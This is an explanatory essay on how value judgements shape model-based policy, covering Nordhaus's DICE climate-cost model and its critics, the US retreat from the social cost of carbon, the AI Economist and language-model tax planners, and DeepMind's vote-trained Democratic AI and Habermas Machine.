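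Nordhaus argues that the discount rate should match what people could earn elsewhere, because money spent on cutting emissions competes with other investments, which return around 5% a year. He doesn't defend his rate as the ethically correct one. If $12 billion invested at 4.4% grows to about $1,000 billion in a century, our descendants would be better off with the fund than with protection that cost more than $12 billion. This is a good argument if somebody sets up the fund and several generations leave it alone. Otherwise it has the same weakness as Kaldor's compensation test, because we could have compensated the losers but didn't.

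### How much is science and how much is values

In *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets* (2020), Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues updated Nordhaus's model to see how its optimum would change. They replaced the equations for how carbon dioxide accumulates and how the planet warms with ones closer to current climate science. They also raised the estimated damage at 3 °C of warming from 2.1% to 6.7% of world output. Three smaller changes concerned other greenhouse gases, the removal of carbon dioxide from the air after 2050, and a limit on how fast the economy can give up fossil fuels.

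They took δ and η from a survey in which 173 experts gave their preferred values. They ran the model once with each expert's pair and took the median result for each year. They also ran it with the median δ, 0.5%, and the median η, 1. The table gives the optimal warming in 2100 in °C.

| Version of DICE | Nordhaus's values | Median of the 173 results | Median δ and η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
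| New climate equations and damages | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| All updates | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

In the fully updated model, optimal warming in 2100 was below 2 °C under 76% of the experts' views and below 1.5 °C under 32%.

The table also shows roughly how much each change contributes. With Nordhaus's δ and η, the other updates lower the optimum from 3.5 °C to 2.0 °C. With the original model, the median δ and η lower it from 3.5 °C to 2.4 °C. Of the total fall of 2.1 degrees to the bottom right-hand corner, the change of values therefore accounts for 0.6 degrees if it is made last and 1.1 if it is made first. The other updates account for the remaining 1.5 or 1.0 degrees. Most of the gap between Nordhaus's optimum and the Paris target therefore came from a disagreement about facts, or at least about forecasts.

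Some of those updates rest less firmly on science than the new climate equations do. The last 0.2 degrees in the first column comes from assuming that methane and other gases follow a pathway from a scenario with strict climate policy. Because this pathway is an input, the model includes those cuts at no cost. Economists also still disagree widely about damages and the cost of cutting emissions. *On the optimality of 2°C targets and a decomposition of uncertainty* reports optimal temperatures from 1.1 to 3.5 °C, depending on the cost of cuts and the discount rate. The survey shows how far the 173 experts disagree about δ and η, but not who is right, and they were not elected to choose these values.

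### The current optimum

Nordhaus has since revised the model himself. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the new version, DICE-2023, in full. In this version, the optimal warming in 2100 is 2.6 °C, compared with 3.6 °C if current policies continue. Damage at 3 °C of warming is now 3.1% of output, and the discount rate starts at 4.5% and declines over time. With a constant discount rate of 2%, or with damages about three times as high, limiting warming to 2 °C also passes the cost-benefit test.

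Barrage and Nordhaus now call this scenario "cost–benefit optimal" instead of "optimal", the label used in earlier versions, to emphasise that it depends on putting money values on the effects of warming and on a standard economic idea of welfare.

Barrage and Nordhaus estimate total wealth, meaning the present value of all future consumption, at $6,540 trillion under current policies. The optimal policy adds $120 trillion, and a 2 °C limit adds $107 trillion. Choosing 2 °C over the optimal policy's 2.6 °C thus costs about $12 trillion, or 0.2% of the total, while staying with current policies costs nearly ten times as much. They explain that the "wealth hill" is flat near its top, so a planner can miss the exact optimum by a fair distance and lose little. These figures assume that every country joins in from 2025 with the same carbon price, which makes all the ambitious policies look better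 than they otherwise would.

Barrage and Nordhaus call a strict 1.5 °C limit infeasible because emissions would have to fall almost to zero within five years. In their model, Hänsel and colleagues could limit warming to 1.5 °C by 2100 partly because they let the temperature exceed that level temporarily.

### Catastrophe, irreversible change and who gets hurt

Other critics think the method is flawed whatever discount rate is used. Adair Turner, a former chairman of Britain's financial regulator, argued in 2019 that Nordhaus was misapplying sophisticated modelling to a decision under extreme uncertainty.

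The standard version of DICE has no randomness, so it can represent a small chance of disaster only by adding to average damage. A 1% chance that warming destroys 99% of all consumption, for example, is an average loss of about 1%. But under DICE's welfare function, with η = 1.45, that risk is about 15 times as bad as a certain 1% loss, because people who have lost nearly everything value each remaining dollar very highly. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman extended this argument in 2009. If the probability of ever larger losses falls slowly enough (a "fat tail"), the expected loss of welfare has no upper limit, and the other parts of the calculation hardly affect the result.

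Nordhaus replies that his model does account for catastrophes, because he adds a kind of insurance premium to the damages. He also says there is no serious evidence that damages have fat tails. The 3.1% damage estimate in DICE-2023 consists of 1.6% from published studies, 1% for tipping points such as melting ice sheets, and 0.5%, set by judgement, for everything missing. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that the published studies generally omit species loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest, and that their own damage formula is not suited to warming above 4 °C.

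Nordhaus is right that the evidence is lacking, but this doesn't show that the tail is thin, because nobody could have much evidence about temperatures that no human society has lived through. Taken at face value, Weitzman's argument would justify spending almost everything on preventing warming, and equally on preventing pandemics or nuclear war. It gives a reason to do more than the standard model's optimal policy, but doesn't determine how much more.

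Irreversible changes fit the model badly too. Damage in DICE depends on the temperature at the time, so if the planet cools again, the damage goes away. Extinct species and collapsed ice sheets won't come back so easily. The planner also knows in advance how costly warming will be and how cheap clean energy will become, which *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* calls a clear simplification. A planner who expected to learn more later would have a reason to pay extra now to avoid steps that nobody can undo. (Power stations are also hard to undo, so this argument can favour waiting before building the wrong kind, but a mistaken investment usually does less lasting harm than a lost ice sheet.)

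Nordhaus expects the worst damage in poor and tropical regions, but DICE has only one average person, so it can't represent who is harmed. In a world of two people with incomes of 90 and 10, warming might destroy 2 of the total of 100. If η = 1, total welfare falls more than five times as much when the poorer person bears the whole loss as when each person loses 2%. DICE records the same 2% loss in both cases. Nordhaus's regional version, RICE, can represent differences between regions but not within them.

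Researchers can correct some of these omissions. *The mortality cost of carbon*, for example, adds deaths from changes in temperature to the 2016 version of DICE and keeps its other assumptions. But finding the optimal policy then requires putting a money value on those deaths. Nordhaus accepts that people have stronger moral grounds to object when economists price human health or the loss of an island culture to rising seas. He argues that some value is still better than none, because the calculation gives no weight to anything without a price.

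A temperature limit can protect such things without pricing them. Barrage and Nordhaus describe their 2 °C scenario as the optimal policy with a precautionary constraint added. On that reading, the $12 trillion is an insurance premium against whatever the damage formula leaves out. Someone who thinks 0.2% of future consumption is a fair price for that insurance can accept all of DICE-2023 and still prefer the Paris target.

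### Where the Paris number came from

Nordhaus regards temperature targets as based on climate history or ecological principles, and he objects mainly that they ignore the cost of meeting them. He says that limiting warming to 1.5 °C would be like "burning down the village to save it" if it meant deep cuts in living standards in poor countries, but that we should of course do it if it turned out to be easy.

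The 2 °C figure seems to have come from William Nordhaus. The Society of Environmental Journalists, in *Economists have workable policy ideas for addressing climate change*, carries a New York Times account of how he came up with it in the mid-1970s, while on sabbatical in Vienna. He reasoned that more than 2 or 3 degrees of warming would take the climate outside the range of the past several hundred thousand years. European environment ministers adopted 2 °C as a limit in 1996, and small island states later pressed for 1.5 °C because they feared that 2 °C would put them under water. Neither number came from weighing costs against benefits.

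The targets have authority instead because nearly every government in the world agreed to them, whereas no parliament has voted on δ. But agreeing to a target is easier than meeting it. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that if countries kept their pledges as of 2022 and continued at a similar pace, warming in 2100 would fall only a third of the way from the current path to 2 °C.

Nordhaus attributes the gap between DICE's optimum and government policy to free-riding. In his example, a country spends $100 cutting emissions and prevents $200 of damage worldwide, only $20 of it at home. Its voters lose $80 unless other countries do the same. DICE includes the full $200 when calculating the optimum, but a government that answers only to its own citizens has good reason to count only $20.

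### The US government stops counting

American agencies have had to decide which of these to count, because they used the social cost of carbon to judge regulations. They had relied on such estimates since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). In 2022 the official value was $51 per tonne. That year *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* estimated the cost at $185, using a discount rate of 2%, and the Biden administration later adopted $190.

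On his first day back in office, President Trump disbanded the group responsible for the federal government's estimates of the social cost of carbon, withdrew its figures and told the Environmental Protection Agency to consider dropping the calculation from federal decisions. In the executive order, *Unleashing American Energy* (Federal Register, 2025), he called the social cost of carbon politicised and poorly grounded in science.

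In May 2025, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House's regulatory office, wrote in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* that the government would no longer keep a uniform estimate, and that agencies would need to put a money value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. Where a law requires agencies to consider emissions, he told them to do the minimum and normally count only effects within the United States. If they need a money value, they are to follow a 2003 budget office circular, whose standard discount rates are 3% and 7%. At 7%, the $1,000 billion loss a century away is worth about $1 billion today.

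Clark gives up money values because he considers them too uncertain. His list of uncertainties includes whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, which climate scientists consider settled, and the choice of discount rate, which is unsettled. The economist Michael Greenstone told the reporter Lisa Friedman that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy.

Estimates of the social cost of carbon have always contained value judgements as well as facts. In DICE-2023, the social cost of carbon for 2020 is $32 with a constant discount rate of 5% and $485 with a rate of 1%. That range does not include zero, but an agency that compares a rule's costs in dollars with climate benefits that have no dollar figure will probably treat those benefits as if they were close to zero.

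## A learned tax policy: the AI Economist

The planner in DICE directly decides how much the world invests and emits. A government that taxes income has less control, because people may work less if they keep less of what they earn. In 1971 the economist James Mirrlees expressed this problem mathematically. The government wants the tax schedule that maximises social welfare, but it can see only people's incomes, not their abilities. Everyone also responds to the schedule in whatever way suits them best.

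Economists have solved simplified versions of the problem on paper. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at the software company Salesforce tried machine learning instead. They built a system called the AI Economist, a small simulated economy in which they trained some programs to earn income and another to tax them.

### Workers who gather, trade and build

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, put four or ten simulated workers on a grid. The workers move around, collect wood and stone, and trade them for coins. With one unit of each, a worker can build a house, which earns it between 10 and 30 coins depending on its skill. Every action costs labour, and building costs ten times as much as taking a step. Each worker tries to maximise its own utility,

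u = (C^0.77 − 1)/0.77 − L,

where C is the coins it holds and L is all the labour it has done. The exponent makes each extra coin worth a little less than the one before. Nobody assigned the workers occupations, but the less skilled learned to gather and sell materials, and the most skilled learned to buy materials and build.

A run covers ten tax years. At the start of each year the planner sets a tax rate, from 0 to 100%, for each of seven income brackets. At the end of the year it collects the tax and shares the revenue equally. It has data on prices, incomes and coins, but not on skill.

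The workers and the planner all learn by reinforcement learning, which is difficult because each side keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. Workers who have only experienced low taxes will respond badly to high ones at first, and the planner may wrongly learn that high taxes are ruinous. The researchers therefore trained the workers without taxes, then exposed them to almost random rates, and only later let the planner optimise in earnest.

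### The formula it had to beat

The main competitor was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the optimal tax on one more coin earned at income z:

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z) × e(z)).

G(z) is the average weight that the planner gives to people with incomes above z, on a scale where the average for the whole population is 1. The term a(z) is larger when few people earn much more than z. The last term, e(z), is the elasticity of income, which measures how strongly people's incomes respond to tax. If people keep 1% more of each extra coin they earn, their income rises by e(z)%.

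For example, suppose the planner gives no weight to the highest earners, so G is 0, and their average income is twice the threshold of the top bracket, so a is 2. With an elasticity of 0.25, the best top rate is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%. With an elasticity of 1, it is 33%.

Saez's formula assumes that each person makes a single decision about how much to work and that nobody's decision affects anyone else's income. Zheng and colleagues first tested their system in such an economy, with 100 workers who chose only their hours. The planner learned nearly the same tax rates as the formula gives, which is good evidence that the training method works where the right answer is known.

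### What the planner achieved

The researchers tried two objectives in the economy with gathering, trading and building. The first is the average of the workers' utilities, weighted by inverse income, so a worker with 10 coins counts ten times as much as a worker with 100. The second is equality multiplied by productivity. The table shows how much better the AI Economist did than Saez's formula on each objective, on a map where workers could move freely between regions.

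| Number of workers | Weighted utility | Equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 12% |
| 10 | 2% | 8.6% |

The comparison on the second objective is somewhat unfair to Saez's formula, which maximises a weighted sum of utilities. The researchers chose the elasticity that gave the formula its best score on equality times productivity, but the formula still wasn't designed to maximise that product. The percentages for utility also need care, because adding the same constant to everybody's utility would change them without changing what any worker does.

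Even the ranking of the existing tax systems depended on the objective. Saez's formula always scored higher on weighted utility than a simplified version of the US federal income tax, but it often scored lower on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers.

An earlier version of the work, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), reported a larger improvement in equality times productivity, 16%. It also described a test of a learned policy on people recruited online and paid according to how they did in the game. The learned policy balanced equality and productivity about as well as Saez's formula and did better on weighted utility. So the policy still worked when people replaced the programs it had trained with, but it lost most or all of its advantage on the original measure.

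### An odd schedule and a way round it

With four workers, the planner learned tax rates unlike any government's. They were highest on income between 39 and 160 coins a year, and lowest in the brackets on either side, from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. US rates rise with income, while Saez's formula gave rates that fell. Under the learned schedule, transfers from the most skilled worker to the others were 46% larger than under the other systems. Zheng and colleagues say the economy is too complex for them to give an intuitive explanation of these schedules. A finance minister would therefore find it hard to defend one in parliament.

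High earners learned to exploit the schedule by bunching their income into some years and earning little in others. Suppose, using invented rates with roughly the right shape, that the tax is 60% on income between 40 and 160 coins and 10% on all other income. A worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 76 a year, or 152 in total. If it earns 40 in the first year and 280 in the second, it pays 4 and then 88, or 92 in total. When rates only rise with income, bunching never saves tax, and the researchers saw none of it under the US schedule. The planner's scores in the table already account for this avoidance, because the workers had learned it during training.

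The simulation also showed that Saez's formula fell short because it assumes that a tax on high earners doesn't affect other workers' incomes. Raising the tax on income between 204 and 510 coins reduced the incomes of the two least skilled workers, who never earned close to that much. The most skilled worker built less and bought less wood and stone from them, which lowered the price.

Zheng and colleagues estimated the elasticity the usual way, by comparing total income under different flat taxes, and got about 0.87. But when they ran the formula with a range of values, it produced the highest welfare with an elasticity of about 3. In the top-bracket example above, using 3 instead of 0.87 would cut the optimal rate from 36% to 14%. An economist who used the correctly measured elasticity in the formula would therefore have chosen the wrong taxes for this economy.

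It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a real country. One builder's decisions change the price of wood in an economy of four workers but wouldn't in an economy of millions, although a tax on all builders still might. The planner's lead over Saez was smaller with ten workers than with four, but two sizes are too few to show a trend.

### What the two objectives reward

The planner learned similar tax schedules for both objectives with four workers, but different ones with ten. The rates followed a different pattern on incomes between 9 and 160 coins, and were lower overall when the planner maximised equality times productivity. The economy, the workers' skills and the learning method were the same for both objectives. More training would not have brought the two schedules together, because the planner was maximising a different objective for each. Somebody has to choose between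 the objectives, unless a program learns one from people's votes, which other researchers have tried.

Neither objective is as straightforward as its name suggests. Zheng and colleagues call the first one utilitarian, but the weights it gives to workers' utilities change with their incomes and always add up to 1. Suppose two workers have done the same amount of labour and hold 10 and 100 coins. Their weighted average utility is 9.75, leaving out the labour, which lowers the score by the same amount throughout this example. If the richer worker gets another 100 coins and the poorer one gets none, the average falls to 9.64. The richer worker's utility has risen, but its weight relative to the other's has halved, so society is worse off by this measure even though nobody has lost anything.

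The second objective behaves differently. The paper defines equality as

1 − Gini × N/(N − 1),

where N is the number of workers. The Gini index is a standard measure of inequality, which is 0 when everyone has the same and (N − 1)/N when one person has everything. The correction makes equality run from exactly 1 down to exactly 0. Productivity is the total number of coins.

To calculate the Gini index, one adds up the gaps between the holdings of every pair of workers and divides by N times the total. When equality is multiplied by productivity, the total cancels, which leaves

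total coins − (sum of the gaps between all pairs)/(N − 1).

Now rank the workers from poorest (k = 1) to richest (k = N). The worker at rank k is the richer one in k − 1 pairs, where each of its coins widens the gap, and the poorer one in N − k pairs, where each coin narrows it. Collecting the terms for each worker gives

equality × productivity = Σ [2(N − k)/(N − 1)] × Cₖ.

This is the sum of all workers' coins, weighted by rank from 2 for the poorest to 0 for the richest. With four workers, the weights are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0. Averaging the poorer worker's coins across every possible pair of workers, then multiplying by the number of workers, gives the same result.

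A weight of 0 means the richest worker's coins count for the planner only as a source of revenue for the others. The following three distributions among four workers therefore get the same score.

| Coins held | Total | Equality | Equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 100 | 0.4 | 40 |
| 0, 20, 20, 20 | 60 | 0.67 | 40 |

The objective gives no reason to prefer any of them, but most people would have a preference. The second is a Pareto improvement on the first, because one worker has 60 more coins and nobody has fewer. An egalitarian who objects to the gap itself would choose the first. In a vote, the third would beat either of the others three to one, but it leaves one worker with nothing.

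In 1976, Amartya Sen weighted people by rank to justify a very similar measure, average income multiplied by one minus the Gini index. In Sen's version, the richest person keeps a small positive weight, so the second distribution scores higher than the first.

The objective also counts workers' coins but leaves out their effort. If a worker with 1,000 coins builds a house for 10 more, it gains about 2.0 units of utility from the coins and loses 2.1 from the labour, so it would do better to rest. Building the house still raises the planner's score, unless that worker is the richest. This may partly explain why the planner chose lower taxes under this objective with ten workers, since lower taxes encourage work.

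### Warnings and criticism

Zheng and colleagues wrote that their results are not ready for real-world policy and are not meant to apply to any particular economy, because the simulation leaves out many of the opportunities, costs and decisions that people face. They also worried that someone might manipulate a larger version of the simulation to increase inequality and then hide behind the AI system's recommendation. In the 2020 paper, they had explicitly declined to endorse the tax schedules they tested on people.

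"The AI Economist" claims that its system avoids Lucas's objection because the simulated workers keep changing their behaviour as taxes change. This is true only of the responses the simulation allows, which don't include emigrating, hiding income, retraining or voting the planner out.

Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that reinforcement learning's successes depend on accurate simulators, and that it can settle on a suboptimal policy without any sign of this. The AI Economist's taxes are therefore the best that the training found, but nobody has shown that they are the best possible.

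### Language models as tax planners

Researchers still use the Salesforce economy as a test. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), for instance, uses a new learning method to set the taxes and again measures welfare as equality times productivity. Other groups have replaced the planner, the workers or both with language models.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *TaxAgent*, had a language model set taxes for 50 households simulated by language models. They scored the result by equality times productivity, and on this measure their planner eventually beat Saez's formula, the US tax and no tax at all. But they gave the planner recent figures for equality and productivity and asked for the tax rates that build the society "you consider best for society", rather than telling it to maximise the score. They present this as a way to avoid contentious calculations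 of welfare. The tax rates still depend on a value judgement, but it now comes from whatever the model absorbed in training, and nobody can read it there.

Their equality formula also differs slightly from the Salesforce one. They subtract the Gini index from 1 and then multiply by (N − 1)/N, whereas the Salesforce formula corrects the index first. In the example with four workers, the equal distribution then scores 30 and the one with a single rich worker scores 41.25, so the two no longer tie. A more basic difference is that productivity was always highest without taxes in the Salesforce economy, but lowest without taxes in theirs.

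Language models may be poor substitutes for taxpayers. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulated a Nepalese town in which 100 language-model agents had jobs, shops and money. When 20 of them received an unexpected cash grant, they spent only 3% to 4% of it over the next two weeks, whereas estimates for human households are usually between 20% and 50%. A planner trained on such households would badly mispredict what happens when a government hands tax revenue back. In the same study, using a different language model changed every outcome measured.

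*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps reinforcement learning but adds rival governments that compete for capital. Each government maximises log(output) × (1 − Gini), where 1 − Gini measures equality. Guo and colleagues say they took the logarithm to keep the numbers manageable, but it also changes how the objective weighs output against equality. If a policy lowers equality by 10%, an 11% rise in output makes up for it when the objective multiplies equality by output itself. With the logarithm, output of 1,000 would have to more than double. Measured in units a thousand times smaller, the same output would be 1,000,000 and would have to more than quadruple. How much inequality the government accepts therefore depends on the unit used to measure output.

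In *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026), a language model tests tax policies in a simulated economy before choosing one. Simulated GDP was about 10% higher in an epidemic, and about 9% higher without one, than when the model chose policies without testing them first. As a measure of success, GDP leaves out how income is shared and how hard people work for it.

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses an objective close to the AI Economist's first one. Its planner maximises the sum of each worker's utility divided by that worker's income. The 100 workers are language models with invented biographies and skills drawn from US census data. In one version, a worker also loses utility if it is dissatisfied with the tax system, so opinions about fairness enter the objective directly. One worker, for example, is an entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success.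 The detailed results contradict the abstract's claim that the planner improves on Saez's approach. In the version that includes dissatisfaction, a schedule that the researchers found by adjusting the planner's rates step by step scored about 10% higher than the planner's own. Both scored far above the US tax.

Karten and colleagues then let the workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept voting each other into office, and the third had about 25% less utility than the other two.

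## A sharing rule trained to win votes: Democratic AI

The researchers who built the AI Economist chose its two objectives themselves, and with ten workers these led to different taxes. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to leave the choice to voters. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), they trained a program to divide money among groups of four people and scored its sharing rule by how many votes it would win. They argue that this way AI researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, don't have to choose a separate objective for each problem.

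### The investment game

One player, chosen at random at the start, gets 10 coins in each of ten rounds. The other three all get the same amount, which is fixed for the group at 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The experimenters multiply the fund by 1.6, and a sharing rule divides it among the players. At the end, the players exchange their coins for real money.

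Koster and colleagues compared their program with three existing rules. The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share. Under this rule, each coin a player puts in brings the group 1.6 coins but brings that player only 0.4, so everyone has a reason to keep their coins and live off what others put in. The libertarian rule returns to each player 1.6 times what that player put in, which removes this temptation but preserves the rich player's advantage. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the fraction of their coins they put in, so giving 2 coins out of 2 earns as much as giving 10 out of 10. It is based on the idea that people should answer for their choices but not for how many coins they happened to start with.

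Suppose the players have 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins. The rich player puts in 5 and the others put in everything. The fund is then 17 coins, which grow to 27.2.

| Rule | Payout to the rich player | Payout to each of the others | Rich player's total, with the 5 coins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

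Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player would have earned more by contributing nothing and keeping all 10 coins. The others would then have received 6.4 coins each instead of 7.8. Real players largely followed these incentives. In a first experiment with 756 people, contributions fell over the rounds under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players soon learned to contribute, but the rich player's contributions stayed flat and were lower when the others were poorer.

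### Training on simulated votes

The program needed far more votes than people could supply, so Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate human players, using data from about 4,000 people in pilot games. They then used these simulated players to train a second network, which set the payouts. At each of 10,000 training steps, this network ran 512 games under its own rule and 512 under a rival rule, collected 2,048 simulated votes, and adjusted its rule to win more of them. The researchers then tested the resulting rule on real people, used the new data to improve the simulated players, and repeated the process.

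The simulated players needed a formula for voting. In the pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was relative payout, meaning the coins received from the fund divided by the player's allowance. If d is the difference in relative payout between rules A and B, added up over the game, a simulated player votes for A with probability

1/(1 + e^(−1.4d)).

For a player with an allowance of 2 coins, two extra coins over the whole game raise d by 1, which takes the chance of winning that player's vote from 50% to 80%. For the player with an allowance of 10, the same change takes ten. The program's objective therefore favoured poorer players, much as the AI Economist's inverse-income weights did, except that these weights came from how people had voted. Raising d from 0 to 1 adds 30 percentage points, but raising it from 2 to 3 adds only about 4, so the program gains little by giving more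 coins to a player who already supports it.

### How people voted

In the main test, 2,508 new players each played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under one of the three baselines, then voted for the one they wanted to play again. The learned rule won the overall vote against each baseline. The preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) gives the breakdown by allowance. The table shows the learned rule's percentage of the vote.

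| Coins of the three other players | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.8 | 62.1 | 43.5 |
| 4 | 70.3 | 66.6 | 51.8 |
| 6 | 62.8 | 58.3 | 58.2 |
| 8 | 68.8 | 57.5 | 51.1 |
| 10 | 70.7 | 59.9 | 64.5 |
| All groups | 66.2 | 60.8 | 54.5 |

The published paper combines the two most unequal settings and reports that the learned rule won 47.4% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule, with no reliable difference between the two. But in the most unequal setting alone, the learned rule lost by 13 points. With 372 votes, this is probably not just luck, although the votes of players in the same group were not independent because they had shared a game. The simulated players had given the learned rule 51.3% in that setting, so they favored the liberal egalitarian rule least in the setting where real players favored it most.

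Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the learned rule paid people according to the fraction of their coins they contributed. The main difference was that it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. A rich player who put in 4 of 10 coins would lose nearly all 4, so both rich and poor players had a strong incentive to put in more. The rule combined help for the poor with a penalty for free riders that none of the three baselines had in this form.

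Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players to divide the fund by hand and offered them £2 per vote. In groups with 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, 62.4% of the players preferred the learned rule to the human referees' divisions (the preprint gives 63.3%). The referees did too little to punish the rich player for holding back and to reward poorer players who gave generously. They had at most an hour's training, while the program had been trained on some 20 million simulated votes, so people might have found an equally popular rule with more practice. The players didn't know which referee was human, and some might have voted differently if they had.

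### A majority that needs the rich player's money

Koster and colleagues also trained a second rule to win votes, using the same kind of network and changing only the simulated players. After each round, these "rational" players adjusted their contributions in whichever direction would raise their own immediate earnings, rather than imitating people. They still voted by the formula taken from human data.

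When the allowances were unequal, the second rule paid the fund mainly to the three poorer players. The rich player soon stopped contributing when real people played, and everyone suffered, including the three players whose votes the rule seemed likely to win. In a group with 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins, the rich player holds 10 of the 16 coins. If everyone contributed everything and the three poorer players split the proceeds, they would get 8.5 coins each. Without the rich player's money, they would get 3.2 each, half of what an equal split of the full fund would have given them.

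Overall, 57.2% of the 736 players preferred the rule trained on imitations of people. When everyone had 10 coins, the two rules were about equally popular, so the rational players were a reasonable substitute for people as long as nobody started with an advantage. The researchers conclude that human data may be crucial for designing such rules. Their comparison supports this well, because both rules had the same objective. The rule trained on rational players did worse because its model of the players was wrong, and changing how votes count would not have corrected that.

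The experiment also suggests why the majority did not take everything. The rich player had only one vote in four but could refuse to contribute. If contributions were compulsory and everyone voted for their own payout, a rule that paid three players 8.5 coins each and the fourth nothing would beat an equal split of 6.4 each by three votes to one. A minority has this leverage only if the majority needs its contributions.

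Koster and colleagues recognise this problem, which political theorists call the tyranny of the majority. They consider it less acute in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged there, as they do in real income distributions. They add that a method of this kind could favour a majority over a minority group if people used it more generally, and that designers could change the objective to protect minorities, much as laws do. The network already has one safeguard, because it treats all four seats alike and so can't learn, for example, never to pay player 2. But it does receive the players' allowances as input, which is how the second rule could single out the rich player. Any stronger safeguard requires somebody to decide which groups deserve protection and how much of the majority's gain to give up for it, which is the kind of decision that voting was supposed to spare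 the designers.

### What the designers still chose

The designers also chose who voted. They recruited players online in Britain and the United States, and gave three of every four the smaller allowance in the unequal groups. The same method might produce a different rule for groups with three rich players and one poor one. The voters also knew which player they were. In a questionnaire after the vote, players' answers about which rule would be better for them personally predicted their votes far better than their answers about fairness or everyone's good. The preprint describes the voting as "mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested". So these players were not much like Harsanyi's impartial observer, who doesn't know whose place she will take. If people vote for their own payouts, adding up their votes shows which rule suits most of them, but they may still think another rule is fairer.

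The researchers also decided what people could vote on. The program trained against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a tournament of simulated elections among blends of the three baselines. A rule that beats one rival may lose to another, and majority preferences can even form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, though the tournament contained no such cycle. Koster and colleagues present the choice of rivals as one way people stay in control. That is a sensible answer to worries about a runaway program, but it weakens the claim that the objective came from the voters.

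Finally, people voted after playing ten rounds under each rule, without anyone describing the rules to them. Koster and colleagues say they don't know whether a description would have changed the votes. Players can learn in ten rounds that holding back brings a poor payout, but citizens might need decades to learn what a tax does to saving or education. They may also feel differently about earned wealth than about coins handed out at random.

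Finding a rule that most players prefer to three serious alternatives is still an achievement, and the researchers did it with real people and real money. They see the method as a way to discover policies that people might like, and leave the decision to adopt one to elected representatives. They write that their results do not imply support for "AI government", in which programs make policy without human intervention.

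Others objected to the name. In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) complain that AI researchers call work on voting and social choice "democratic" in a sense only loosely connected to the word's political and historical meaning. The complaint fits this experiment in at least one respect, because the players could choose between two rules but could not propose a third.

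### The Habermas Machine

Some of the same researchers later removed that restriction by letting people write what they thought. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of language models that drafts a statement for a group to endorse. The researchers named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

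Typically, five people each write a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses these predicted rankings to hold an election and shows the group the winners. The participants then rank those statements themselves and criticize the top one, and the system uses their criticisms to produce a revised set. As in Democratic AI, the objective is approval and much of the voting is simulated, but the options can include anything a language model can write.

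Over 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. Groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time over one written by a trained participant who was paid a bonus for success. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative, though no better at including the minority's view. The groups also became less divided. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read one another's opinions did not converge.

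Tessler and colleagues tested whether the majority's opinions were crowding out the minority's. They converted the texts into numbers that represent their meaning, and estimated how much the statements drew on each side. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, which were written after they had a chance to object. But as participants changed their own views, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in only 20% to 26%. A minority can therefore have more than its share of influence on the text and still lose members. This is harmless if a good argument persuaded those members and worrying if they switched because they felt outnumbered, but the measurements can't distinguish the two.

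### Is agreement the right objective?

Critics of the Habermas Machine mostly question its objective rather than those results. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* points out that the designers built the system to produce agreement and then counted agreement as success, so they assumed from the start that consensus is the goal of democracy. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design narrows what counts as political and gives people a secondary role in their own deliberation. Habermas himself might have had doubts about the system, since the critic Volpe, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), notes that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus.

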